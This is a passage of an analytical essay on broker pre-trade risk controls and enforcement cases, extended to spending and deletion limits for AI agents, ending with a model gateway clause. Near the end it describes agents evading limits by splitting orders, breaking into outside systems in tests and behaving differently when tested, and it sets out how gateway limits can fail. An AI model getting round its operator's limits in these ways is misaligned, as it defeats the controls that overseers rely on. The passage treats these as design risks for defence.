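Knight, Goldman, Merrill and Citigroup drew attention because their mistakes moved prices. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, also examines brokers that have had no public accident and publishes the faults its examiners find. In 2026 it was still reporting several of the faults it had reported in 2017.

### Faults that examiners keep finding

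Each FINRA publication cited here describes thresholds that were too high or that firms could not justify. *Market Access Controls* (2017) describes a broker that let certain traders at an affiliated firm buy hundreds of millions of dollars of securities each, and several billion between them, without data to support those limits. The *Market Access Rule* chapter of FINRA's 2022 report lists firms that could not show why their thresholds were reasonable, as do the chapter's 2025 and 2026 editions.

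A customer's effective limit can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. If a broker gives a customer three trading platforms with a $10 million limit on each, the customer can reach $30 million unless the broker counts all three together. FINRA described this problem in 2017. The two latest editions describe a similar problem with message throttles, where a customer with ten ports, each limited to 100 messages a second, can send 1,000 a second.

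Another recurring fault is that brokers temporarily raise a customer's limit for a busy day, such as when a share index changes its members, and then forget to lower it or to record why they raised it. Citigroup did much the same with its price trigger in March 2020. FINRA recommends that brokers return raised limits to their old values, and some brokers use software that does this automatically.

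Some brokers exempt certain orders from a control. In 2025 FINRA gave the example of limit-on-close orders, which trade in the closing auction at a set price or better and which some firms exempted from their price checks. In the 2026 edition, FINRA added market makers' pegged orders, whose prices follow the market automatically, and other aggressively priced types. There is often a sensible reason for such exemptions, since an ordinary price check can reject good auction orders, but the exempt orders then need their own check. Knight's price collar had a similar gap for orders meant for the opening auction.

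A broker may use controls that a vendor or trading venue supplies, but it must set the limits itself. In 2017 FINRA found brokers in the bond market that had let a private trading venue choose their thresholds. Some weren't sure what the thresholds were, and some couldn't explain how the vendor's controls worked. FINRA repeated the finding for the bond market in 2022 and 2025. In 2026 it dropped the reference to bonds and added exchanges to the venues that were setting brokers' limits.

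FINRA does not report how many firms it examined or what share had each fault, so its findings do not show whether the faults are becoming rarer. Much of the wording is also identical from one edition to the next, which may be because examiners keep finding the same problems or because FINRA keeps the text as a standing warning. A 2026 case suggests that at least some of the problems do recur.

### TD Securities and a fault it had promised to fix

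Nasdaq Texas, one of Nasdaq's exchanges, censured TD Securities (USA) and fined it $85,000 over weak pre-trade controls. Many of the faults began at Cowen, a broker that merged into TD Securities in December 2024. According to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, the faults lasted from at least 2 November 2021 to 12 April 2026, almost four and a half years.

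FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* gives the settings, in a summary that doesn't name the firm but matches the case. One control limited the size of each order to 500% of the stock's average daily volume over the previous 20 days. In a stock that trades 100,000 shares a day, an order for 500,000 would have passed. The firm later cut the limit to 30%, which would be 30,000 shares for the same stock. FINRA had used 500% as its example of an unreasonable setting in 2017, four years before the start of the period covered by the Nasdaq Texas case.

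The firm's price control allowed orders up to 5% away from the market in shares priced above $50. Nasdaq Texas's guideline for clearly erroneous trades in such shares is 3%. The control would therefore have allowed a $104 bid for a $100 share, even though the exchange might later treat the trade as clearly erroneous. The firm gave no reasonable explanation for the difference.

Cowen also did not apply the price control to orders that clients amended electronically. If a client entered an order at $100 and then changed it to $150, the control would have checked only the first price. Until July 2025, the firm had no adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, the same gap that Citigroup's auditors reported in 2020.

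Cowen had already settled with four self-regulatory organisations in September 2023 over the volume control and the unreviewed overrides. It told them that it had fixed the problems or was doing so, which was untrue. Nasdaq Texas treated this as an aggravating factor. (FX News Group reports that neither firm has a relevant disciplinary history, which is hard to square with the 2023 settlements.)

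The Cowen case reflects worse on the Market Access Rule than Knight's in one respect. Cowen's review of overrides remained inadequate for nearly two years after regulators had found the faults, penalised the firm and accepted its assurances, whereas nobody outside Knight knew about the gap in its controls until the firm lost its money.

### Morgan Stanley and Wedbush in 2014

Two cases from 2014 show how a broker can have the required limits and still fail to control its customers.

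Morgan Stanley had a hard block on the total each customer could trade in a day. The limit for Rochdale Securities, another broker, was $200 million, Morgan Stanley's standard figure for new customers. On 25 October 2012, Rochdale trader David Miller began buying Apple shares through Morgan Stanley. The customer he claimed to be trading for had supposedly asked for 1,625 shares, but Miller bought 1,625,000, planning to share the profit if the price rose and to call the purchase a mistake if it fell.

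When the orders approached the limit, Morgan Stanley raised it to $500 million, and later that afternoon to $750 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014) describes how an employee asked a supervisor sitting nearby for an increase, the supervisor entered it and chose a reason from a menu, and a second supervisor confirmed it. The reason chosen both times was "trading style". The firm had no written guidance on when to approve an increase, and it produced no record of ever refusing one when a customer's order was too large for the limit.

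Goldman's system had let one person lift a block. Morgan Stanley required two supervisors, but this made no difference because neither had to investigate. The employee asked Miller, who was committing the fraud, whether the orders were a mistake. One of the supervisors thought the credit limits existed mainly to catch typing errors, and so had little left to check once Miller said the orders were intentional.

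The soft blocks did no better. Miller's trades set off 20 warnings about individual orders, and staff released every order within seconds, in one case after nine seconds.

Morgan Stanley executed about $525 million of the purchases. If it had kept the original limit, it would have blocked roughly $325 million of that. But Miller bought nearly half of his shares without going through Morgan Stanley, and he might have found another way to buy the rest too. Apple's price fell, and Rochdale lost $5.3 million and no longer had enough capital to trade.

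Customers of Wedbush Securities could change many of the firm's risk limits. Wedbush was one of the five largest firms by trading volume on Nasdaq, and about 50 customers used its sponsored access to trade some 10 billion shares a month. The SEC (2014) found that 80% of these customers used trading platforms that they owned or leased from someone else. They could change the risk settings on those platforms or switch off some of the regulatory checks.

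Shortly before most of the rule took effect in July 2011, Wedbush collected e-mails from many of the platforms' suppliers saying that Wedbush had direct and exclusive control of the settings. The firm had no contract with those suppliers and kept no record of the settings, so it could not tell whether a customer had changed them.

In April 2011 an exchange told Wedbush that a large customer was sending a type of order Wedbush had not authorised. Wedbush told the platform's supplier to close the route. By November the customer had opened such a route again, without Wedbush's knowledge. Exchanges also sent Wedbush daily reports of possible wash trades, in which someone trades with himself to fake activity. Wedbush did not follow up on most of them, and when it did, it often accepted the customer's word that nothing was wrong.

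Wedbush can't plausibly have misunderstood the rule. Jeffrey Bell, one of the three senior employees mainly responsible for these controls, had submitted Wedbush's comment letter to the SEC in 2010. Nine days before the rule took effect, the firm cited the requirement of exclusive control in a presentation to SEC staff. The SEC also found that Bell and his colleague Christina Fillhart received bonuses that depended partly on their division's profits, and therefore on how much these customers traded. The SEC had worried about this conflict of interest in 2010, but in this case Wedbush already had a legal duty to run the checks.

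### How a limit can fail

The smaller cases include CODA Markets, which ran a private trading venue and also gave subscribers direct access to exchanges. Nasdaq (2021) said the firm's supervision and regulatory controls had been deficient since the rule took effect in July 2011, and that direct access had since become the firm's largest source of revenue. FINRA (2021) counted hundreds of millions of orders that had reached the market without reasonably designed controls. Nasdaq (2017) faulted a broker for giving every customer the same default credit limit of $50 million. According to Mondaq's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Charges for Deficiencies in Market Access Controls*, Roth Capital Partners did not record why it had released orders that a soft block had stopped.

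One broker's control paused customer orders larger than 40% of a stock's average daily volume but exempted orders that stayed inside the firm. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* explains that a programming error labelled one algorithm's orders as internal when they were going to public markets. In January 2023, an order to sell 140,000 shares, worth about $18,000, bypassed the control. The order was nearly ten times the control's limit and drove the price from 13 cents to 0.02 cents in under a minute. A dollar limit low enough to stop an $18,000 order would be impractical, so brokers also need a limit tied to each stock's volume.

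The table sorts these cases, and those of Knight, Goldman, Merrill and Citigroup, by how the limit failed. Several firms appear more than once because they had more than one fault.

| How the limit failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Absent: the firm had no such limit | Knight (firm-wide capital threshold), Citigroup (value of a basket), CODA Markets |
| Misplaced: the check was at the wrong point or in the wrong hands | Knight (checks before the router), Wedbush (settings that customers could change) |
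| Unconnected: the limit existed but could not stop an order | Knight ($2 million account limit), Goldman (capital threshold) |
| Miscalibrated: the number was too high or too loose | Merrill, Goldman (pre-market price checks), Citigroup (15% price trigger), TD Securities, the broker with the $50 million default |
| Not applied to some orders | Knight (opening-auction orders), TD Securities (amended orders), the broker with the coding error |
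| Overridden: someone lifted the limit or released the order | Goldman (message throttles), Morgan Stanley, Citigroup (pop-up warnings), Roth (reasons not recorded) |
| Alert ignored | Citigroup (284 alerts), Wedbush (exchanges' reports) |

These are selected cases, so the number in a row doesn't show how common the fault is. But in these cases, no dangerous order got through a hard block that the firm had connected to its orders, set at a sensible level, applied to every order and left in place. This is encouraging about the mechanism, but regulators usually judge a limit after it has failed, when almost any limit that let the order through looks too loose.

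Some of the faults are also easier to find in advance than others. A test order above the limit would reveal a limit that is missing or unconnected, and testing every type of order would reveal an exemption. Comparing the limit with a year of normal orders would show whether it is far too high. Neither test would have caught the weakness at Morgan Stanley, where the hard block worked until the supervisors raised it. An examiner would have to read the log of past increases and check how many requests the firm had refused. FINRA's 2026 edition lists tests of hard blocks and separate reviews of released orders among its effective practices, but firms do not have to adopt either in that form.

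### Whether the penalty or the loss deters

Knight paid a $12 million penalty after losing more than $460 million, so the penalty added less than 3% to the cost of its mistake. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two British regulators fined it more than that, about £61.6 million (roughly $78 million). Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty, but Rochdale bore the $5.3 million loss.

American penalties under the rule have been small. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put the fines of the first ten years at about $80 million. Knight lost nearly six times that in one morning. If the SEC's estimate of 1,375 brokers is right, the fines averaged about $5,800 per broker per year, while the SEC expected compliance to cost each broker about $82,000 a year. TD Securities' fine for almost four and a half years of weak controls was $85,000, close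 to the expected cost of one year's compliance. Nasdaq Texas settled it together with a similar matter for a total of $225,000.

A made-up example shows when fines of this size matter. A broker can fix a weakness in its controls for $200,000 a year. Otherwise, it has a 1 in 200 chance each year of an accident that costs $100 million, and a 1 in 10 chance of a $100,000 fine. The expected loss from accidents is $500,000 a year, which justifies the repair. The expected fine is only $10,000 a year, which would not justify it by itself.

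If exchanges cancel enough of the mistaken trades to remove 92% of the loss, about the proportion that Goldman was spared, the expected loss falls to $40,000. Even with the fine added, the broker saves money by not fixing the weakness.

Fear of losses therefore deters best at a firm that trades its own money and expects its bad trades to stand. It works poorly where customers or other investors bear the loss, as in the Morgan Stanley case, or where exchanges undo most of the damage, as they did for Merrill. Deterrence then depends on the penalty, which has seldom been large enough except in Citigroup's case. The broker with the coding error paid $125,000 over a related matter in 2022, but was fined only $70,000 for the January 2023 crash. The incidents may have differed in seriousness, but a smaller fine is a poor way to discourage repeated trouble.

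Even the risk of a large loss deters managers only if they think it could happen to them. After losing $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight repaired only the fault that had caused the loss. A regulator can at least impose a small fine before a disaster happens, and the fine can lead an examiner to return and check whether the firm has fixed the problem, although that took years at Cowen.

Regulators also use sanctions other than fines. The SEC (2014) made Wedbush admit wrongdoing and hire an independent consultant, as well as pay $2.44 million. Penalizing the people who decide how strict the controls are could deter more per dollar than penalizing the firm, but Bell and Fillhart together paid a little over $85,000, about a fifth of the $415,000 in bonuses that the SEC's order records.

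Bashur and Eckert, lawyers at WilmerHale, complain instead that the SEC has left brokers to learn what the rule means from settlements and a patchwork of informal guidance. This is fair for some charges. For example, the rule does not explicitly require a broker to match its price control to an exchange's guideline for cancelling trades. But the lack of clear guidance does not excuse a volume limit of 500%, which FINRA had publicly called unreasonable, or a firm's failure to make the repairs it had promised.

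### The orders that nobody counts

Enforcement cases include bad orders that got through and weak controls that examiners found, but not the orders that a control correctly stopped. The enforcement record would look the same whether ten accidents in a year came from 20 dangerous orders, meaning the limits failed half the time, or from 10,000, meaning they almost always worked.

The number of cases can also rise because regulators are looking harder. The FCA's more favourable 2025 review is a useful check on the enforcement record because it did not start from an accident, but it covered only ten firms.

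Firms could supply some of the missing numbers from the counts of triggered controls that ESMA now expects in Europe. Those counts would need sorting, since a block may have stopped either a mistake or a legitimate large order. Exchanges also have petitions like the 200 or more that Merrill filed over clearly erroneous trades. A yearly total of these petitions for all brokers would help to show whether mistakes are reaching the market less often, though any decline could be partly due to price bands, which have prevented some of the worst trades since 2013.

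Even a clear fall in mistakes would not prove that the Market Access Rule had caused it. The rule applied to every broker with market access at the same time, so there is no similar group of brokers without it to compare them with. Exchanges introduced price bands and kill switches soon afterwards, and Knight's loss must have led many firms to check their systems. Futures traders were outside the rule and might serve as a rough comparison, but futures exchanges already had safeguards, such as the pause that helped on 6 May 2010.

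*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) measured the rule's effect on trading costs rather than errors. It studied November 2011, when brokers had to start checking customers' orders against credit and capital thresholds before sending them out. As the industry had predicted, the checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. But liquidity improved and trading became cheaper.

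The explanation is that slowing orders down reduces market makers' losses to fast traders. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $50.01 and news arrives that makes them worth $50.05. A fast enough trader buys at the old price, and the market maker loses four cents a share. It has to recover such losses by charging everyone else a little more. If a credit check delays the fast trader, the market maker has time to change its price, so it loses less often and can offer better prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the whole saving went to the investors who traded with market makers.

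This weakens the main economic objection to the rule, that the checks would make trading more expensive for investors. It is also indirect evidence that many brokers put the checks between their customers and the market, because a control that was never implemented would not slow orders down. It does not show whether the brokers chose sensible limits, since a computer compares an order with a $10 billion threshold as quickly as with a $10 million one.

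## Applying the trading rules to AI agents

The trading rules already apply to some AI agents, because in 2026 brokers began to let customers connect agents to their accounts. The American broker Robinhood (2026) launched its service on 27 May, along with a virtual credit card that an agent can use for shopping. In *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, Adoni (2026) lists ThinkMarkets, IG and eToro among the brokers that offer similar services.

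The customer picks an AI system such as Claude or ChatGPT and connects it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside apps and services. The agent can then look up prices and place orders. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests some instructions that ordinary trading software could follow, such as buying $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day. Others leave much more to the agent, such as building a portfolio of little-known companies from news and industry reports.

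Most Robinhood customers have not handed their trading over to AI agents. Adoni reports that the accounts attracted at least 50,000 of the company's roughly 14 million active users in a month. A Robinhood executive told The Information, a technology news site, that some customers appear to use the accounts mainly for research.

### The checks on an agent's order

Robinhood lets customers put money into a separate account for AI agents. An agent can see all of a customer's accounts but can trade only in this one, so a $2,000 deposit works as a hard block on what it can spend. At first, agents could trade only shares and could not bet on a fall in price, so the customer could not lose more than the $2,000. By July, Robinhood had added options and cryptocurrencies, according to the comparison site Finder.

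The deposit limits the loss but doesn't prevent foolish trading. If the agent buys and sells the whole balance 200 times in a year and loses 0.1% each time, the account shrinks to about $1,640, even though each order looks normal. Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, most AI models lost money and traded too much.

The order must also pass pre-trade controls. The Market Access Rule requires whichever broker sends it to an exchange to check its price and size, look for duplicates, and count it against a credit threshold. According to FINRA, the rule covers shares, options and exchange-traded funds, but it covers crypto assets only if they count as securities. An agent's order for $400 of bitcoin therefore probably falls outside the rule, even though it goes through the same app.

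Robinhood says that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and the Market Access Rule does not require it to. The rule applies to orders, whether a person or a program wrote them, and a gateway can reject a $4 million order from a $2,000 account without any information about the agent.

Robinhood's warnings depend more on the agent's cooperation. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings and another that places the order, but no requirement to use the first before the second. The customer can review trades beforehand or tell the agent to trade without asking. If approval depends on the agent asking for it, it is a limit inside the software, and an agent that misreads its instructions may skip it. Finder reported that Robinhood was still introducing trade approvals for outside agents in July.

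European law may require more of the broker. An agent that chooses the price or quantity of an order meets the EU definition of algorithmic trading, even if the customer approves each order. When one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA (2026) treats the executing firm as an algorithmic trader that must comply with RTS 6. If a client with direct electronic access is not an authorised investment firm, the firm that provides the access is solely responsible for compliance. On a strict reading, a broker could be responsible for tests, throttles and a kill function for an agent that a customer set up. But ESMA seems to have had professional firms in mind, and it is unclear whether supervisors would apply all these requirements when the customer has only $2,000.

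ESMA also expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithms to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. This is easy for an AI agent, because its orders come through the broker's server and the broker can close the connection without the AI company's help.

### What regulators have said

American regulators have mostly said that existing rules apply whatever the technology. FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in December 2025, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a client note from the law firm Debevoise. In a January post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, senior FINRA official Greg Ruppert listed "trade execution agents" among the types of agent that brokers were exploring. He warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take so many steps that nobody can trace a decision.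 But he said the post created no new requirements and that FINRA's rules, which are meant to be technology neutral, continue to apply.

The Finance Magnates opinion article *AI Trading Doesn’t Need New Rules, It Needs Better Governance* argues for keeping the current rules on the grounds that AI changes only how customers form and express their instructions. Customers have long used software to trade automatically, and with AI they still choose the strategy while the broker still provides access.

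Order limits carry over to AI agents, since a $5,000 cap works the same way whether a person, a script or an AI agent wrote the order. The comparison with trading scripts is less convincing for instructions. A script treats the same input the same way each time, but the models in the contests Adoni describes made very different decisions when given identical instructions. An agent can send an order that is well within every limit but isn't what its owner wanted.

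Other parts of financial law fit agents badly. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, notes that US commodities law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. If an agent generates and withdraws orders by its own logic, it is unclear whose intent counts. When an agent recommends trades, it is also unclear whether the investment adviser is its developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers.

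Pre-trade limits apply regardless of intent. A message throttle set at 100 orders per second blocks the 101st without anyone having to prove what the agent meant by it. This makes limits easier to apply to AI agents than the rules on fraud and manipulation.

On 23 June, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC's chairman about AI agents in retail accounts. They raised brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers. They also asked whether existing securities law is sufficient or Congress should act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

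A week later, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) questioned the existing rules more directly in her speech *Agents of change*. She said that regulators' frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that it would probably be unrealistic to have a person review everything an agent does. In a news report on the speech, Seers (2026) called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

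The trading cases support Breeden on human review. Morgan Stanley's staff cleared 20 warnings about a fraudster's orders within seconds, and Citigroup's trader clicked through 711 warnings without reading to the end. Review is even harder when an agent acts quickly. An agent that places an order every two seconds places 1,800 an hour, but a person who needs 30 seconds to check each order can check only 120.

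Breeden was more tentative about kill switches. She said research could explore whether authorities need a way to restrict or halt trading across a whole market, much as circuit breakers do now, in case faulty AI models set off a crash. The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of agents might lead them to herd. There is some time for this work. Breeden cited a review by the industry standards body FMSB (2026) in saying that trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly.

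Her concern about herding is reasonable, because many agents share a few underlying models. Adoni counted ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect AI systems, and nine of them allow Claude. If 50,000 agents each bought $400 of the same small company's shares after the same headline, they would spend $20 million in total, though every order would be within its own limits. Controls on individual participants would not catch the problem, as in the flash crash of 2010.

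### Borrowing the controls for other agents

Several writers would apply similar controls to AI agents outside trading. *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay by the blogger meelod, draws on a trading failure in which software acted faster than its owners could understand or stop it. It argues that once AI systems take actions, people have to design "the conditions under which action is possible" instead of approving each action. A pre-trade control does this, since someone at the broker decides in advance that $400 orders are acceptable and nobody has to approve each one.

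Banks are considering similar controls for AI agents. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) argues that checks during development are not enough for autonomous agents, and that controls must also work at the point of execution and leave complete, tamper-evident records. *MI9*, by Wang, Singhal and colleagues, proposes a system that would let banks monitor agents in real time and authorise their actions, because nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour before deployment. The Power Peg fault at Knight was also not fully predictable in advance.

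Irene Aldridge, who wrote a textbook on high-frequency trading, prefers to have AI check AI. In an interview with Robinson in *How Trading Is Becoming Autonomous*, she describes teams of agents modelled on a trading floor, where one agent pursues profit, another limits risk and a third handles compliance. She thinks regulators will need their own agents.

A checking agent could catch mistakes that fall within a dollar limit, such as ordering 300 chairs for a firm of 12 people. But it may miss the same mistakes as the agent it checks, especially if both use the same underlying model, and nobody can say in advance how large a mistake it might let through. Aldridge herself says that trading agents sometimes try random actions by design. A fixed limit sets a known maximum, so a checking agent makes more sense as an addition to it than as a replacement.

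Lawmakers have not turned these ideas into numerical limits for agents outside finance. Adoni points out that the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The Act also sets no limit on how much an agent may spend or how many files it may delete. Breeden says Britain's finance ministry plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents. Even within finance, American bank regulators left agentic AI out of the model risk guidance they revised in April 2026 because the technology is new and changing quickly, according to quintona's *Agent Risk Management*.

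For now, companies and their customers mostly set the numerical limits on AI agents. Robinhood's credit card for agents has a spending limit that only the customer can change. The customer also decides whether the agent needs approval for every purchase or only for those above a certain amount, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*.

### How well the comparison holds

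Trading rules rely on the fact that a stock exchange accepts orders only from its members, so checking every member's orders covers the whole exchange. An AI agent with a browser, an e-mail account and its owner's passwords can act in many places, and its actions don't have to pass through any single point where they could all be checked. Robinhood advertised its official connection as an alternative to the "workarounds or unofficial APIs" (software connections) used elsewhere, so some agents were evidently connecting in other ways.

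However, a company can build a gateway for its own agents by giving them no passwords and making them send every request to a server that holds the passwords. Payments also have a natural gateway, since a bank or card issuer has to approve each one. This approach works well for an agent inside a company's systems, but much less well for one on a home computer where the owner is already logged in to their accounts.

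Possible harm from trading can be measured in money, but other work has no such common unit. Even in a brokerage account, the $2,000 deposit caps only what the agent can lose by trading. The agent can also read the account numbers, balances and order histories of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Robinhood warns that this information leaves its security environment once it goes to an AI provider. A leak could cost the customer far more than $2,000, and trading limits would not detect it.

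However, brokers limit shares, messages and percentages of daily volume as well as money, because an order worth only $18,000 once drove a stock's price down to almost nothing. An agent's gateway could likewise keep separate counts of e-mails sent, records read and files deleted. A broker can compare a customer's total exposure with a single credit threshold, but the gateway cannot combine its counts this way because they have no common unit. Someone would have to set a limit for each kind of action and would probably forget some.

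A broker can lose its licence, and a customer's mistakes can reduce its capital. Most companies involved with AI agents have less at stake, and their contracts pass the risk to the user. Finder found that all four agentic trading providers it looked at left responsibility with the customer. Robinhood's *Friday Agent Agreement* makes the customer responsible for any losses in the agent's account. LexBlog expects the developer, the platform and the user to dispute who is responsible when an agent causes harm, unless Congress provides a clearer framework.

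Contracts do not settle the matter, because a broker's terms with customers do not release it from its duties to regulators. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, says that "the AI did it" will not excuse a broker's inadequate surveillance. She expects responsibility to fall on whoever has control and can prevent harm. If she is right, the company that runs the gateway would be the natural gatekeeper. But a firm that hosts a customer's files currently has little to lose when an agent deletes them, so it would need an incentive to prevent this. Knight also showed that having a licence and capital does not guarantee that a firm will prevent harm.

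Exchanges can cancel some trades, but nobody can recall a confidential file that the wrong person has read. This difference supports stricter limits on agents, because an advance check is more useful when an action is harder to undo. Even in trading, firms can't count on cancellation. It spared Goldman about $462 million, but Knight and Citigroup got little or no such relief, and the main purpose of a pre-trade control is to avoid relying on it. Many agent actions can also be delayed. A system can hold a deletion for 30 days with little disruption, while an order to buy shares at today's price is useless next month.

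The Market Access Rule binds all competing brokers, but most other fields have no such common duty for agents. If one company's agent stops after ten purchases in a minute and a rival's keeps going, some customers will prefer the rival until something goes wrong. Breeden noted that AI firms and payment systems are each developing their own protocols for agents, so there may be no single place to apply a common limit. Card networks could set one for card purchases without new legislation, because their rules bind all the banks that issue their cards, but they could not limit other actions, such as deleting files.

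The comparison with trading systems is weakest when an AI agent tries to get around its limits. Knight's router did enormous damage, but it did not try other routes to the market. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

An agent can also get around a limit while trying to be helpful. Suppose its owner asks for a $12,000 computer system, and the gateway rejects the order because it exceeds a $5,000 per-order limit. The agent might then buy the same system as three sets of parts for $4,000 each. All three orders would pass, although a daily limit would still cap the total the agent could spend this way in a day.

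Traders have also evaded controls. Wedbush's customer reopened a route that the firm had told a supplier to close, and ESMA's guidance forbids traders to split a rejected order into smaller ones. The trading rules therefore already allow for evasion. But they rely partly on people's fear of fines, dismissal or prison. An AI agent does not have that fear, so its limits have to work without deterrence.

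This makes it essential to keep the limits in a separate system and to test that system directly. Breeden referred to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, so it is risky to infer from an agent's good behaviour that it will stay within bounds. Testing the gateway is more reliable. A tester can send it an order for $5,001 and see whether it rejects the order. Even so, a gateway is software and may have flaws, and brokers did not have agents that are good at finding flaws in mind when they built theirs.

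### A purchasing agent with three limits

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy office supplies. The agent sends its orders through a gateway that allows at most $5,000 an order, $20,000 a day and 10 orders a minute. When a supplier's website stops sending confirmations, the agent treats its $400 order for chairs as failed and repeats it every two seconds.

The order limit doesn't help, because each $400 order is 8% of the limit. The agent places ten orders in the first 18 seconds, and the rate limit blocks the eleventh two seconds later. If the gateway then keeps the agent shut off until a person intervenes, the company has committed $4,000. If the gateway only makes the agent wait for the next minute, the agent can commit another $4,000 each minute and reaches the daily limit in the fifth minute.

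Without the rate limit, the daily limit stops the agent at $20,000. The fiftieth order brings the total to that amount, and the gateway blocks the fifty-first order, 100 seconds after the first.

Now suppose there is no rate limit and the daily limit counts only settled purchases. The orders settle the next day, so the count stays at zero while the agent keeps buying. If it places a $400 order every two seconds, it places 43,200 orders in 24 hours and commits $17.28 million, 864 times the daily limit.

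| Limits in force besides the $5,000 order limit | What stops the agent | Amount committed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate and daily limits, with a shut-off after any block | Rate limit, after 20 seconds | $4,000 |
| Rate and daily limits, with a fresh start each minute | Daily limit, in the fifth minute | $20,000 |
| Daily limit that counts orders when placed | Daily limit, after 100 seconds | $20,000 |
| Daily limit that counts only settled purchases | Nothing in the first 24 hours | $17.28 million |

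The supplier would probably notice or run out of chairs long before the agent had ordered $17.28 million worth. Paying by card would also be safer, because issuers generally count a purchase against the limit when they authorise it, before it settles. But companies often buy on account and pay the invoice later, so a badly designed system could make this mistake. In 2010, Goldman asked the SEC for a milder version of this approach, in which brokers would measure customers' limits by executed trades.

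A human approval step might not catch the fault either. If the company requires approval only for purchases above $500, nobody reviews the $400 orders. A duplicate-order check would be better. If it allowed three identical orders an hour, it would stop the agent at $1,200. It would also block a manager who wanted a fourth set of chairs, but the manager could explain the order to someone.

The daily limit has less obvious weaknesses. If the count resets at midnight, the agent could spend $20,000 just before and another $20,000 just after. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this. The limit can also fail when several copies of the agent place orders at the same moment. Suppose the day's total is $19,600 and 50 copies each send a $400 order. If the gateway checks every order against the old total before updating it, all 50 pass and the total rises to $39,600. To prevent this, the gateway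 has to reserve the money for one order before it checks the next.

### A harm that costs nothing

Suppose the same agent also maintains the company's list of 8,000 suppliers, and a manager asks it to remove duplicates. It mistakes different branches of the same business for duplicates and deletes 6,000 records. The company no longer knows some of the prices it agreed or the accounts it should pay. But the agent has spent nothing and placed no orders, so its usage against all three limits is still zero.

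A rate limit on the agent's commands might not help, because one database command can delete all 6,000 records. The gateway has to count the records each command would affect instead. With a cap of 50 deletions a day, the agent would have left 7,950 records in place on the first day, and someone would have had time to notice.

The cap would be a nuisance if the list really contained 2,000 duplicates, since removing them would take 40 days. The company could set a higher cap if it kept deleted records for a month and could restore them. Either way, deleting the record of the company's largest supplier counts the same as deleting the record of one that closed years ago, so the cap limits the number of mistakes the agent can make but not how serious they are.

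### A model clause

The clause below is a draft for the company in the example, which it calls the operator. Another company would need different numbers.

1. The operator shall send every order from the agent through a gateway whose settings the agent cannot change, and shall give the agent no other means of buying.
2. The gateway shall reject any order that (a) exceeds $5,000, (b) would raise the agent's commitments over any 24 hours above $20,000, or (c) would be the agent's eleventh in any 60 seconds.
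3. The gateway shall count each order from the moment of approval, whether or not the purchase has settled. It shall add together the orders from all accounts, cards and copies of the agent, and shall remove an order early only if the seller confirms its cancellation.
4. After a rejection under 2(b) or 2(c), the gateway shall block all further orders until a named employee has examined the recent ones and recorded why the agent may resume.
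5. Only a named employee outside the department that uses the agent may raise a limit. The employee shall record the reason, and the old limit shall return automatically within seven days.
6. Before first use, after every change to the gateway or the agent's access, and at least every three months, the operator shall send test orders above each limit and record whether the gateway rejects them.
7. The gateway shall allow the agent to delete no more than 50 records in any 24 hours, and the operator shall keep each deleted record recoverable for 30 days.

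Most of these provisions respond to a failure in trading. Knight had a limit that could not block orders, a flaw that a test under paragraph 6 would have exposed. Paragraph 3 addresses the mistake of brokers that gave a customer several platforms and failed to add up the limits. Citigroup left a temporary increase in place for 26 months, which paragraph 5 would have ended after a week.

Paragraph 4 is deliberately inconvenient because the rate limit in the example keeps the loss to $4,000 only if the agent stays off. As with a kill switch, somebody still has to deal with what has already happened, here by cancelling or returning nine unwanted chair orders. The employee also has to investigate, which Morgan Stanley's supervisors never had to do.

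The clause would still allow the agent to buy $20,000 of the wrong chairs every day, as long as it placed the orders slowly. It would also let the agent e-mail the supplier list to a competitor, because the drafter covered deletions but overlooked e-mail.
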